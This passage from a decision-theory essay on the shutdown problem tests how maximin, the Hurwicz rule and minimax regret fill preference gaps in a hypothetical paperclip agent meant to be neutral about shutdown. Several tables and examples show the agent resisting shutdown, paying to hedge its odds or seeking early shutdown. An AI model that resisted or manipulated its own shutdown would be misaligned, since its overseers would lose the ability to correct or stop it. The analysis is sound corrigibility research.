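The theorem also assumes that the incomplete ranking already compares every pair of constant options, so all the gaps in her preferences come from not knowing the probabilities. The paperclip agent, by contrast, knows the exact probability of each trajectory, and its gaps are between the trajectories themselves.

### Caution about utilities

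A theorem about sets of utility functions in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) is closer to the agent's case. The paper studies lotteries over sums of money. The decision-maker has a set of utility functions that all increase with money but differ in risk aversion.

Each function gives a lottery a certainty equivalent, the sum of money that would be as good as the lottery if received for certain. In their example, a woman faces an even chance of $0 or $10,000, which is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her, depending on the function. If someone asks what she would pay for it, she cautiously answers $3,500 at most. Formally, if c(p, v) is the certainty equivalent of lottery p under function v, the value of p is the lowest c(p, v) across all functions v in the set.

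Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive this rule from much the same two conditions. The completion must keep every ranking on which all the functions agree. And unless a lottery is at least as good as a certain sum under every function, the completion must rank the sum at least as high as the lottery. Their slogan for the second condition is "when in doubt, go with certainty". They also require that more money be better than less and that every lottery have a certainty equivalent in the completed ranking. They prove that exactly one completion meets these conditions, and that it ranks each lottery by its lowest certainty equivalent.

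This rule does not need the common scale that maximin needs, because certainty equivalents are sums of money and stay the same if we double a utility function or add a constant to it. Fabio Maccheroni had earlier studied the version that uses the lowest expected utility, which is maximin as this section defines it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that under that version even a certain sum has several values, one for each function, whereas its certainty equivalent is always the sum itself.

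The difference matters for explaining how people choose. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This violates Independence, because each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of the corresponding option in the first. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with only two utility functions. The lowest certainty equivalent is about $2,904 for the 80% chance, which is less than $3,000, but about $535 for the 20% chance and $530 for the 25% chance. The later *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) also uses caution and uncertainty about one's utility function to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect. These results make caution plausible as a description of people, but give less reason to build it into an artificial agent.

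### What could be a sure option?

We can't apply the theorem to the paperclip agent by replacing the guaranteed sum of money with a guaranteed trajectory. Consider a short trajectory with 1 paperclip, a short one with 0 and a long one with 3. The agent has no preference between the long trajectory and either short one. Since all three are guaranteed, caution applies in both directions, so the long trajectory must be at least as good as each short one and vice versa. The long trajectory therefore ties with both short ones, which means they tie with each other, and the agent no longer prefers more paperclips to fewer. Default to Certainty leads to a contradiction, because it would require each of two unranked trajectories to be strictly better than the other.

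Guaranteed sums of money avoid this problem because all the utility functions rank them in the same order. The paperclip agent's utility functions all give the same ranking only for trajectories of the same length. The theorem therefore applies to this agent only if we use trajectories of a single length in place of sums of money.

Suppose we use short trajectories in place of money. For each function, we ask how many paperclips a guaranteed short trajectory would need to be as good as a given lottery. (The number can be fractional or negative, so that every lottery has an answer.) Under short-zero scaling, a short trajectory with n paperclips has a utility of n under both functions, so the answer is the lottery's expected utility. For example, Allow is as good as a guaranteed short trajectory with 0.8 paperclips when b = −4, and with 1.6 when b = +4. The proof for money also works here,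 so the cautious completion is maximin with short-zero scaling. By the same reasoning, using long trajectories instead gives maximin with long-zero scaling.

| What counts as safe | Lowest value of Allow | Lowest value of Resist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain short life (short-zero) | 0.8 | −1.8 | Allow |
| A certain long life (long-zero) | −2.4 | 1.4 | Resist |

The verdict reverses because "go with certainty" means a certain early shutdown in one row and a certain late shutdown in the other. The theorem does not determine which to use, and neither do the agent's preferences if it satisfies POST. Choosing a scale therefore reintroduces a view about shutdown that the gaps were meant to exclude.

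### Paying for an early shutdown

Developers could respond by choosing short-zero scaling, since it leads the agent to allow shutdown. But the agent might face a different decision, in which people plan to leave it running and it can either go along with this or use one paperclip's worth of effort to get itself shut down early.

| Option | Short trajectory | Long trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 paperclip, probability 0.1 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.9 |
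| Seek | 0 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.1 |

Leave is better than Seek by one paperclip at each length, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose Leave. Under short-zero scaling, Leave has expected utilities of −0.8 and 6.4, and Seek has −0.2 and 0.6. Maximin compares the lower value for each option, −0.8 for Leave and −0.2 for Seek, so the agent chooses Seek and gives up one paperclip at each length to be shut down early.

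A little algebra explains both choices. Write m for a lottery's expected number of paperclips and q for its probability of a long life. Under short-zero scaling, its expected utility is m + bq. This is lowest at b = −4 for every lottery, so maximin gives each lottery a score of m − 4q, and the function with b = +4 never affects a choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that in their model too, if one function gives every lottery its lowest value, the decision-maker behaves exactly like an expected utility maximiser with that function. So the short-zero agent allowed shutdown for the wrong reason. It treats a long life as equivalent to losing 4 paperclips, and that penalty outweighed what it could gain by running for longer.

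Long-zero scaling produces the opposite bias. The score becomes m − 4(1 − q), as if the agent lost 4 paperclips by having a short life. The agent then correctly chooses Leave, which scores 2.4 against −3.4 for Seek, but it resists shutdown in the original example.

| Scaling | Allow or Resist | Leave or Seek |
|---|---|---|
| Short-zero | Allow | Seek |
| Long-zero | Resist | Leave |
| What Neutrality requires | Allow | Leave |

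The agent will give up more paperclips when the bonuses are larger. Seek moves 0.8 of the probability from a long life to a short one. If b ranges from −B to B, the short-zero agent values that shift at 0.8B paperclips, before we count the paperclips it expects to make in a longer life. At B = 1,000, this is 800 paperclips. Wider ranges of b bring the utility set closer to fully satisfying POST, so the better the set represents the agent's gaps, the more the agent will give up to change its shutdown time.

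An agent that seeks shutdown may seem less worrying than one that resists it, but it would not be neutral either. Thornley expects shutdown-seeking agents to be of little use, although he also points to work that is more favourable to them.

### Paying to hedge

Range normalisation over the four original trajectories, under which maximin selects Allow over Resist, treats the two functions more evenly. Now suppose the agent has a third option, Hedge, which loses one paperclip at each length, as Resist does, but raises the probability of a long life only to 0.55. Hedge gives a 0.45 chance of a short life with 0 paperclips and a 0.55 chance of a long life with 2 paperclips.

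| Option | Chance of a long life | b = −4 | b = +4 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10% | 0.933 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| Hedge | 55% | 0.300 | 0.471 | 0.300 |
| Resist | 90% | 0.067 | 0.771 | 0.067 |

Under maximin, the agent chooses Hedge, so it gives up a paperclip at each length to raise its odds of a long life from 10% to 55%. Neutrality forbids this sort of trade.

Which function gives the lowest value now depends on the lottery. Allow probably leads to a short life, so its lowest value comes from b = +4, and the agent can raise that value by making a long life more likely. Resist probably leads to a long life, so its lowest value comes from b = −4. Between these extremes, some lotteries have the same value under both functions. For example, a 43.75% chance of a long life with 2 paperclips, and otherwise a short life with none, is worth 0.375 under both. On this scale, such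 lotteries take the place of a guaranteed sum of money, so a cautious agent treats a near-even gamble on its own shutdown as the safe choice.

The agent will also give up paperclips to reduce the chance of a long life if that chance is high enough. Suppose the trajectories have 1 and 3 paperclips as before, and the chance of a long life is 95%. The lowest value is then 0.367. The agent would give up a paperclip at each length to bring the chance down to 43.75%, because that lottery's lowest value is 0.375.

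The worst-case rule produces a preference for hedging in other cases too. In Gilboa and colleagues' model, someone who knows nothing about the odds might consider a bet that pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other exactly as good as the reverse bet. She may still prefer an even mixture of the two, which is worth half in either state. Gilboa and colleagues think a reasonable person could defend this preference, and they use it to explain why the complete ranking need not satisfy Independence. The defence is plausible when the mixture protects her against not knowing the odds. But the paperclip agent isn't ignorant of anything, and it is hedging over the time of its shutdown.

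An agent that can toss a coin may resist shutdown even without a third option. An even chance of Allow or Resist is worth 0.5 under both functions, which is more than twice the lowest value of Allow. So an agent that ranks Allow above Resist would still rather toss a coin between them, and would then resist shutdown half the time.

### Do gaps make an agent exploitable?

An agent could avoid these biases by leaving the gaps in its preferences unfilled. The main argument against doing so is that someone could exploit the gaps. Suppose the agent is due to have a long life with 3 paperclips, and someone offers it a short life with 1 paperclip instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. For the same reason, it may then swap the short life for a long life with 2 paperclips. It has now lost a paperclip through two swaps that its preferences allowed. Philosophers call such a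 series of trades a money pump.

The agent could protect itself by refusing any swap that it doesn't strictly prefer, but that has a drawback too. It would refuse to swap the 2-paperclip long life for the short life, or the short life for the 3-paperclip long life. It might do better to agree in advance to accept some of each kind of swap, in proportions that left its overall chance of a short life unchanged. This would turn some long lives with 2 paperclips into long lives with 3. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with preference gaps play strictly dominated strategies, meaning that they could do better by their own preferences. If so, capable agents might fill their gaps to avoid the loss, and shutdown neutrality might not last.

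Thornley replies that an agent can keep its preference gaps and avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. An agent that plans ahead will see that the two swaps together leave it with a worse long life than it started with, so it won't plan to make both. If it accepts the short life, it will refuse the second offer. Some philosophers think this is irrational, because the agent's choice between a short life with 1 paperclip and a long life with 2 depends on what it gave up earlier. Thornley answers that developers only need to know whether an artificial agent can choose this way, and don't need it to meet every standard of rationality.

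Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives the reply a formal basis. He distinguishes money pumps that force an agent into a loss, because it strictly prefers each step, from those that only permit one. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent picks from the plans that are acceptable now one that none of the others strictly dominated earlier. He proves that agents who follow this rule avoid both kinds of money pump, whether they re-plan at every step or reason backwards from the end. The result for backward reasoning holds even when the agent is uncertain how things will turn out.

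The rule might still lead an agent to behave more and more as if its preferences were complete. For example, after giving up a short life with 1 paperclip for a long life with 2, the agent will always refuse a short life with 0. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He argues that if the agent knows what choices lie ahead, any such pattern was already part of the plan it freely picked at the start. For an agent that doesn't know, he proves that no gaps in its preferences close unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually unranked options limits how many can close.

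### Maximin in sequences of choices

If an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation by planning ahead, the threat of exploitation gives it little reason to fill those gaps. Filling them with maximin would also create a new problem, because maximin violates Independence.

Suppose an agent has two utility functions. The first assigns 4 to x and 0 to y, the second assigns 0 to x and 4 to y, and both assign 1.5 to z. A fair coin toss between x and y has an expected utility of 2 under both functions, so a maximin agent prefers the toss to z. But x and y each have a minimum utility of 0, so after the toss the agent will swap whichever one it got for z if offered the trade. It then ends up with z for certain, which both functions rank below the toss. The maximin agent strictly prefers to make this swap, while an agent that left the gaps in its preferences unfilled could make it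 but would have no preference for doing so.

The agent could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse z. But this strategy, called resolute choice, also protects agents with gaps, so it gives them no reason to adopt maximin. Alternatively, the agent could reason backwards from the end, foresee that it will swap, and accept a loss of up to 0.5 under each function to prevent the later offer.

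Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argues that even agents who reason backwards are incoherent if they give up Independence, and that it is better to give up completeness. His argument assumes that a plan stays acceptable when we replace an option at a later choice with one that the agent will then find equally good. Maximin violates this assumption. Once the coin has landed, the agent is indifferent between what it has and an option worth 0 under both functions. But replacing both x and y with that option lowers the value of the coin toss from 2 to 0. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, agrees that the argument depends on how we model later choices between equally good options. She finds it more persuasive than its critics had supposed, but also considers ways to resist it.

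The paperclip agent faces the same difficulty when it tosses a coin between Allow and Resist. If the coin lands on Resist and the agent can still change its choice, it will switch to Allow, whose lowest value is higher. An agent that foresees this has a reason to choose Hedge instead, and give up a paperclip to fix the odds of its shutdown in advance.

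## The Hurwicz rule

Maximin takes no account of how good an option might be. In 1951, Hurwicz proposed a rule that also counts an option's highest value. For a utility set U and a weight α between 0 and 1, the score of a lottery p is

H(p) = α × (lowest Eₚ[u] over all u in U) + (1 − α) × (highest Eₚ[u] over all u in U).

The agent chooses the option with the highest score. The rule is the same as maximin when α = 1, and only the highest value counts when α = 0. Denœux calls α the pessimism index. In his investment example with α = 0.5, a stock that pays 22, 76 or 25 scores 49, and one that pays 4, 96 or 1 scores 48.5. Under maximin, the first stock scores 22 and the second scores 1.

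Counting the highest value as well as the lowest might correct the bias that maximin produced in the shutdown example. Under short-zero scaling, the lowest value counts against a long life and the highest counts in its favour, so a suitable α might balance the two.

### Why only the extremes count

Hurwicz was interested in decisions where the evidence is too thin to assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he cared less about this formula than about the whole class of rules that look only at an option's best and worst outcomes. Some rules in that class use weights that change with the outcomes. He showed that a rule belongs to the class if it meets four conditions, which the post simplifies:

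- The ranking is reflexive and transitive.
- An option that is at least as good in every state ranks at least as high, and one that is better in every state ranks higher.
- Swapping the utilities of an option between states makes no difference.
- If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, merging those states does not change how the options rank.

An example shows why the middle values don't matter. One option has utilities 0, 0 and 1 in three states, and another has 1, 1 and 0. Each has the same utility in the first two states, so we can merge those states. The options then have utilities 0 and 1, and 1 and 0, and they are equally good because they differ only in which state has which utility. So the original options are equally good too. Swapping utilities between states turns 1, 1 and 0 into 0, 1 and 1, which is equally good, so 0, 0 and 1 is as good as 0, 1 and 1. Raising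 the middle value from 0 to 1 therefore makes no difference, and by the second condition, neither does raising it part of the way.

Arrow and Hurwicz published a tidier version of this result in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1972). They do not assume a fixed list of states, so their idea of complete ignorance goes beyond not knowing which state is more likely. John Milnor studied such rules in *Games Against Nature* (1951). He gave conditions that single out the rule with a fixed α, as the follow-up post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) recounts.

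The derivation also reveals a weakness in the rule, which ranks an option with values 0, 1 and 1 equal to one with values 0, 0 and 1, even though the first is never worse and is better in one state. If we require the better option to rank higher, the four conditions contradict each other. The post and Gustafsson both attribute the contradiction to the condition about merging states. The follow-up post suggests weighting every value, from the lowest to the highest, which avoids such ties if all the weights are positive.

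The merging condition is easier to defend for a utility set, in which utility functions take the place of states. We can add an average of two functions to the set without changing the agent's preferences. The average lies between the values it combines, so the lowest and highest values stay the same. A rule that gives weight to every function can rank the options differently after this addition.

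Suppose the paperclip agent used the plain average of its functions under short-zero scaling. With b = ±4, the average bonus is 0, so Allow scores 1.2 and Resist scores 1.8. We then add a function with b = −3, which is seven eighths of the b = −4 function plus one eighth of the b = 4 function. The average bonus falls to −1, so Allow scores 1.1 and Resist scores 0.9. The agent would stop resisting because we had described the same preferences with three functions instead of two. The Hurwicz rule avoids this problem, and discarding non-maximal options first prevents the rule from choosing an option that ties with a better one.

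### Security and potential

The Hurwicz rule can also be derived as a way to complete an incomplete ranking. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, start from the same model as Gilboa and colleagues. The model has an incomplete ranking, based on unanimity across a set of probability distributions, and a complete ranking for forced choices.

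Gilboa and colleagues linked the two rankings with Caution, which favours constant options. Frick and colleagues replace Caution with security-potential dominance. This condition requires the complete ranking to put option f at least as high as option g if f is more secure than g and has more potential. Security and potential are both defined using the incomplete ranking. Option f is more secure than g if f is at least as good as every constant option that g is at least as good as. It has more potential if every constant option that is at least as good as f is also at least as good as g.

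They also assume some standard properties, including a weak form of Independence that applies only to mixtures with constant options. If we mix each of two options with the same constant option, in the same proportions, their ranking must stay the same.

The proof has three steps. First, an option f is at least as good as a constant option under every distribution only if the constant is worth no more than f's lowest expected utility. So one option is more secure than another when its lowest expected utility is higher, and has more potential when its highest expected utility is higher. The complete ranking can therefore depend only on these two numbers.

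Next, let 1 − α be the score of an option whose values run from 0 to 1 across the distributions. By weak Independence, stretching or shifting an option's values stretches or shifts its score by the same amount. An option whose values run from m to M is the 0-to-1 option stretched by M − m and shifted by m, so its score is m + (1 − α)(M − m) = αm + (1 − α)M, with the same α for every option.

The incomplete ranking also makes α identifiable. In one example from Frick and colleagues, someone thinks that one state has a probability between 1/6 and 5/6 and that two other states are as likely as each other, and she uses α = 3/4. She makes the same choices as someone who puts the first state's probability between 1/3 and 2/3 and uses maximin. We can only tell them apart by asking which comparisons each finds uncontroversial.

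Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, complete a different ranking, which compares options by their best cases and by their worst cases. Their example is a basketball fan who judges young players by their "ceiling" and "floor", and considers one player more promising than another only if his ceiling and floor are both at least as high and at least one is higher. For the same set of distributions, this criterion ranks more pairs than unanimity does, because the distributions between the best and worst cases no longer have to agree. But it leaves a pair unranked when one option has the higher floor and the other the higher ceiling.

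Bardier and colleagues prove that, given much the same standard properties, every completion of this ranking is a Hurwicz rule with a single α. (If the ranking takes its best and worst cases from different sets of distributions, the formula does too.) The choice between Allow and Resist depends on α because, under short-zero scaling, Allow has the higher worst-case value (0.8 against −1.8) and Resist has the higher best-case value (5.4 against 1.6).

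### From probabilities to utilities

Like the theorem by Gilboa and colleagues, both assume that the incomplete ranking already compares every pair of constant options. The paperclip agent violates that assumption because its ranking has gaps between guaranteed trajectories.

Suppose we count every guaranteed trajectory as a constant option anyway. Allow is then at least as good as a guaranteed short life with 0.8 paperclips, but Resist is not. Resist is at least as good as a guaranteed long life with 1.4 paperclips, but Allow is not. So neither option is more secure than the other, and security-potential dominance does not apply to the choice.

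As with maximin, the proof works if we count only trajectories of one length as constant. Counting only short trajectories gives the Hurwicz rule with short-zero scaling, and counting only long ones gives it with long-zero scaling.

The derivation's use of Weak Independence is also a problem, because a neutral agent must reject that condition whichever lives we treat as constant. In Thornley's coin-toss example, mixing two lotteries with a guaranteed long life reversed a neutral agent's choice between them, which violates the condition if long lives count as constant. A mirror image of the example shows the same for short lives.

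### The thresholds in the example

With b = ±4, the scores of the two options depend on α as follows.

| Scaling | Allow | Resist | The agent allows shutdown if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-zero | 1.6 − 0.8α | 5.4 − 7.2α | α is above 0.594 |
| Long-zero | 4.8 − 7.2α | 2.2 − 0.8α | α is below 0.406 |

No value of α leads the agent to allow shutdown under both scalings. At α = 0.5, the agent resists under both, because Allow scores 1.2 and Resist scores 1.8. These scores are the expected numbers of paperclips, so the agent behaves as if it had a single utility function with b = 0.

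Other values of α also reduce the set to one function. Let m again be a lottery's expected number of paperclips and q its probability of a long life. Under short-zero scaling, the lottery's lowest value is m − 4q and its highest is m + 4q, so its Hurwicz score is m + 4(1 − 2α)q. The agent maximises expected utility with a bonus of 4(1 − 2α) for a long life. Under long-zero scaling, the bonus has the opposite sign. Choosing α therefore means choosing one function, with b between −4 and +4, to fill every gap.

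Range normalisation over the four original trajectories gives a more encouraging result at first. Allow has the higher ceiling (0.933 against 0.771) and the higher floor (0.229 against 0.067), so it wins that comparison at every α. The Hedge option, which maximin chose on this scale, beats Allow only if α is above 0.866.

But a lower α replaces hedging with the opposite bias. Suppose α = 0.25 and the agent has a 60% chance of a long life, with 1 paperclip in a short life and 3 in a long one. This lottery scores 0.643. If the agent gives up half a paperclip at each length to raise the chance of a long life to 90%, the new lottery scores 0.690, so it makes the trade. The highest value now counts for most of the score, and that value rises as a long life becomes more certain.

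### A tie is not a gap

Under short-zero scaling, some values of α pass both of the tests in the previous section. At α = 0.75, a long life carries a penalty of 2 paperclips. A long life with 3 paperclips then scores 1, as does a short life with 1. A long life with 2 scores 0, as does a short life with none, so the agent gains nothing by changing the odds. Allow beats Resist by 1 to 0, and Leave beats Seek by 1 to 0. Any α between 0.594 and 0.906 leads to the same two choices.

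This balance depends on the number of paperclips at each length. Suppose α is still 0.75 and the odds are unchanged, but resisting or seeking shutdown loses the agent only half a paperclip at each length. The table shows the effect of adding one paperclip to the long lives or to the short ones.

| Paperclips before any cost | Allow | Resist | Leave | Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short 1, long 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
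| Short 1, long 4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Short 2, long 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The agent makes both neutral choices in the first row. It gives something up to resist shutdown when the long lives have an extra paperclip, and to bring shutdown about when the short lives do.

Under unanimity, the agent has no preference between any short life and any long life in the table, even with the extra paperclip, so these are preference gaps. Under the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.75, a short life with 1 paperclip ties with a long life with 3, so improving either one creates a preference. Changing α only changes which lives tie. At α = 0.875, the short life with 1 paperclip ties with a long life with 4 and beats the one with 3. Thornley's theorem shows that all complete preferences have this problem.

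### Who would set α?

To set a balanced α, developers would need to know how many paperclips the agent expects to make in a short life and in a long one. They would also need to know what the agent values, since they are setting an exchange rate between paperclips and a longer life. POST was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Choosing a suitable α would require more precision as the bonuses grew. If b ranges from −B to B, the bonus under short-zero scaling is B(1 − 2α). With B = 4, the agent passes the two original tests for any α between 0.594 and 0.906. With B = 1,000, α must lie between about 0.5004 and 0.5016. As the utility set comes closer to fully satisfying POST, a smaller error in α is enough to make the agent pay to change its shutdown time.

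If developers let training set α, it would be hard to check what the agent had learned. Under short-zero scaling, an agent with bonuses of ±4 and α = 0.75 makes the same choices as a maximin agent with bonuses of ±2. Both act as if a long life meant losing 2 paperclips. To tell the two agents apart, someone would have to find out which of an agent's choices reflect its preferences and which only fill gaps in them.

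α might also change over time. In the theorem by Frick and colleagues, it is constant across options at any one time, but they allow it to change when the person learns something, and suggest that surprising news might change it. Suppose the paperclip agent starts with α = 0.75 under short-zero scaling, then learns something that lowers α to 0.5. The agent would begin to resist shutdown in the original example, although its utility functions and the odds were unchanged.

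Developers might instead vary α deliberately so that short and long lives always tie. α would be 0.75 when a long life produced 2 extra paperclips and 0.875 when it produced 3. The agent would then treat a short life with 1 paperclip as equal to a long life with 3 in one decision and to a long life with 4 in another, while still preferring a long life with 4 to one with 3. No complete ranking allows this, so varying α would reproduce the gap that the Hurwicz rule was meant to fill. To calculate α, the agent would also have to consider the paperclips at each length separately, and it could apply a decision rule to those directly.

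## Minimax regret

Maximin and the Hurwicz rule score each option by its own values alone. Minimax regret compares each option with the others on the menu. The agent works through four steps:

1. For each utility function in the set, find the highest expected utility that any available option has.
2. Subtract each option's expected utility from that figure. The difference is the option's regret under that function.
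3. Take each option's largest regret across all the functions.
4. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

For a utility set U and a menu M, the largest regret of a lottery p is

R(p, M) = the maximum, over all u in U, of (the highest E_q[u] over all q in M, minus Eₚ[u]).

"Regret" here means only a shortfall, so an agent can use the rule without feeling anything. With b = ±4, the regrets in the shutdown example are as follows.

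| Utility function | Best option | Regret of Allow | Regret of Resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4 | Allow | 0 | 2.6 |
| b = +4 | Resist | 3.8 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The agent chooses Resist. Unlike a maximin agent, it makes the same choice under short-zero and long-zero scaling, but Neutrality forbids that choice.

Like maximin, minimax regret can turn a unanimous preference into a tie but never reverses one, and the agent can avoid these ties by discarding non-maximal options first. On a finite menu, this doesn't change the regrets of the remaining options. For each discarded option, some remaining option is at least as good under every function, so the best available value under each function stays the same.

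### Two options and the midpoint

The choice between Allow and Resist depends only on the midpoint of the range of b. The expected utility of Resist minus that of Allow is 0.6 + 0.8b. Suppose b runs from L to H and the functions at the two ends rank the options differently. Allow's largest regret is then 0.6 + 0.8H, and Resist's is −(0.6 + 0.8L). The agent resists if Allow's is larger, which happens when the midpoint, (L + H)/2, is above −0.75. If all the functions rank the options the same way, the same test selects the higher-ranked option.

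So only the midpoint of the range matters, not its width or the functions between its ends. The agent resists with a range from −4 to +4 and with a range from −1,000 to +1,000, because both have a midpoint of 0. With the wider range, Allow's largest regret is 800.6 and Resist's is 799.4.

The same reasoning works for any two lotteries in the example, because the difference between their expected utilities is always linear in b. A minimax regret agent with two options therefore behaves like an expected utility maximiser whose bonus for a long life is the midpoint. If the midpoint is 0, it maximises expected paperclips, as the Hurwicz agent did with α = 0.5.

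Developers could try to move the midpoint. The agent chooses Leave over Seek if the midpoint is above −3.25, so any midpoint between −3.25 and −0.75 gives the neutral choice in both tests. This is the Hurwicz rule's balanced α in another form, and it too fails when the number of paperclips changes and becomes harder to set as the range widens. For example, a range from −1,000 to +990 has a midpoint of −5, which is low enough to make the agent choose Seek.

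### Doubling one function

Minimax regret still requires the functions to share a unit. If we double the function with b = −4, Resist's regret rises from 2.6 to 5.2. Allow's largest regret is still 3.8, so the agent now allows shutdown. Any multiplier above about 1.46 has this effect.

The normalisations that could supply a unit lead to different choices. Range normalisation over the four trajectories divides the regret under b = −4 by 3 and the regret under b = +4 by 7. Resist's regret becomes 0.87 and Allow's 0.54, so the agent allows shutdown. Adding a long life with no paperclips to the list changes the first divisor from 3 to 5, which lowers Resist's regret to 0.52, so the agent resists. Variance normalisation over the original four gives regrets of 2.33 for Resist and 1.25 for Allow, so the agent allows shutdown.

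Even a unit that favours Allow doesn't make the agent neutral. With the b = −4 function doubled, the agent chooses between two options as if it had a single bonus of about −1.33. Suppose resisting reduces the paperclip count by only half a paperclip at each length, and the long life has 4 paperclips before that reduction. Resist's largest regret is then 2.6 and Allow's is 5.1, so the agent gives up paperclips to resist.

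### The axioms

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested the rule in 1951, although *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) points out that he did not endorse it. In 1954 Milnor published axioms for both minimax regret and maximin. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives a modified version of these axioms that shows how the two rules differ.

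Their setting is a choice among acts whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of the world. Both rules rank the acts on any one menu completely and transitively, put an act that is better in every state higher, and ignore how the states are labelled. Both also vary continuously with the payoffs, ignore duplicate states, and treat a coin toss between two equally good acts as at least as good as either. The rules part over two further conditions:

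| Condition | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Only for mixtures with a constant payoff | In full |
| Adding an option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Always | Only if the new option is never uniquely best |

A new option is "never uniquely best" if, in every state, some existing option does at least as well. Puppe and Schlag prove that each rule is the only one that satisfies both the shared conditions and the conditions in its own column.

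Much of the proof for minimax regret uses independence, which lets us mix all the options with the same background risk until the best available payoff is equal in every state. The option whose largest shortfall from that payoff is smallest then also has the highest minimum payoff. In the shutdown example, setting the utility of the best available option to zero under each utility function has the same effect. Allow then has utilities of 0 and −3.8, Resist has −2.6 and 0, and maximin chooses Resist. Minimax regret is thus maximin with a reference point that moves whenever the best available option changes.

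Satisfying Full Independence counts against minimax regret here, because a neutral agent has to violate that condition. In Thornley's coin-toss example with b = ±4, the largest regret is 4.6 for lottery X and 0.2 for lottery Y. The coin toss halves both figures, so a minimax regret agent chooses Y with or without the toss, whereas a neutral agent switches from X to Y.

The axioms do not supply the missing unit either. The condition about labels implies, in effect, that a shortfall of 2.6 is equally bad in any state. For a utility set, this presupposes that we can already compare 2.6 under one function with 2.6 under another. Puppe and Schlag make a related point about states. If every possible payoff in a recession is below every payoff in a boom, the axioms no longer single out minimax regret, because a rule that ignores one of the two states also satisfies them. They conclude that minimax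 regret requires comparability across states even though it uses only differences within each state.

More recent work focuses on the rejected condition, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It says that an option the agent does not choose should not affect its choice among the others. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gives axioms for a decision-maker driven by anticipated regret. Savage's rule, extended to a set of probability distributions, is a special case. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unifies several such models. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes the two weaker conditions that Stoye keeps. Under these, adding an option that the agent does not choose can't change its decision if all the options have constant outcomes, or if the new option is never uniquely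 best.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) lists axioms that the minimax regret rule satisfies when rankings may vary with the menu. Anscombe and Aumann had shown that some of these axioms yield ordinary expected utility when the same ranking must hold for all menus. This suggests that letting rankings vary with the menu is a significant concession, since it accounts for much of the difference between a regret agent and an expected utility maximiser.

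### An option the agent never takes

Suppose b is either −5 or +4. The midpoint is −0.5, so the agent resists when Allow and Resist are its only options. We now add a third option, Stop, which guarantees a short life with 1.5 paperclips.

| Option | Regret, b = −5 | Regret, b = +4 | Largest regret | Largest regret without Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Resist | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
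| Stop | 0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | |

The agent now chooses Allow. It doesn't choose Stop, but adding Stop raises the best available value under b = −5 from 0.7 to 1.5, which adds 0.8 to Resist's largest regret. Allow's largest regret comes from the other function, so it doesn't change. The agent would still choose Allow even if Stop left a 1% chance of a long life with 1.5 paperclips. The largest regrets would then be 3.8 for Allow, 4.15 for Resist and 3.86 for Stop.

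An unused option can also push the agent towards resisting. Suppose b is either −5 or +3, so the midpoint is −1. When the only options are Allow and Resist, their largest regrets are 3.0 and 3.4, so the agent allows shutdown. Then it discovers Entrench, which guarantees a long life with 2 paperclips.

| Option | Regret, b = −5 | Regret, b = +3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
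| Resist | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Entrench | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |

The agent switches to Resist because it now knows a surer way to keep running, although it doesn't use it.

Such reversals are common under the rule. Denœux's investor, for example, first chooses a stock that pays 49, 70 or 2 in the three economic scenarios. A new stock that pays 0, 100 or 0 then raises the best payoff in the second scenario from 96 to 100. This raises the chosen stock's largest regret from 26 to 30, so the investor switches to another of the original stocks, whose largest regret is still 27. Denœux considers this a strong reason to reject minimax regret as a standard of rational choice. However, *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that a dominated option can't affect the ranking, so the rule can't produce the decoy effect, in which adding a plainly inferior product to a shelf changes what people buy.

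No single completion of the agent's preferences fits these choices, because a completion ranks Allow and Resist the same way in every menu, while the agent takes Resist from the first pair and Allow from the menu that adds Stop. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) reaches the same conclusion using a player who is indifferent among three of her four actions but strictly favours one of those three when another of them is removed. No preference order can represent such choices, so theorists describe the rule with a choice function, which lists what the agent would take from each menu. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) starts from choices on menus for the same reason.

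With more than two possible lengths, the utility functions can differ by more than a single bonus b, and then even choices from pairs may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three functions value three options like this.

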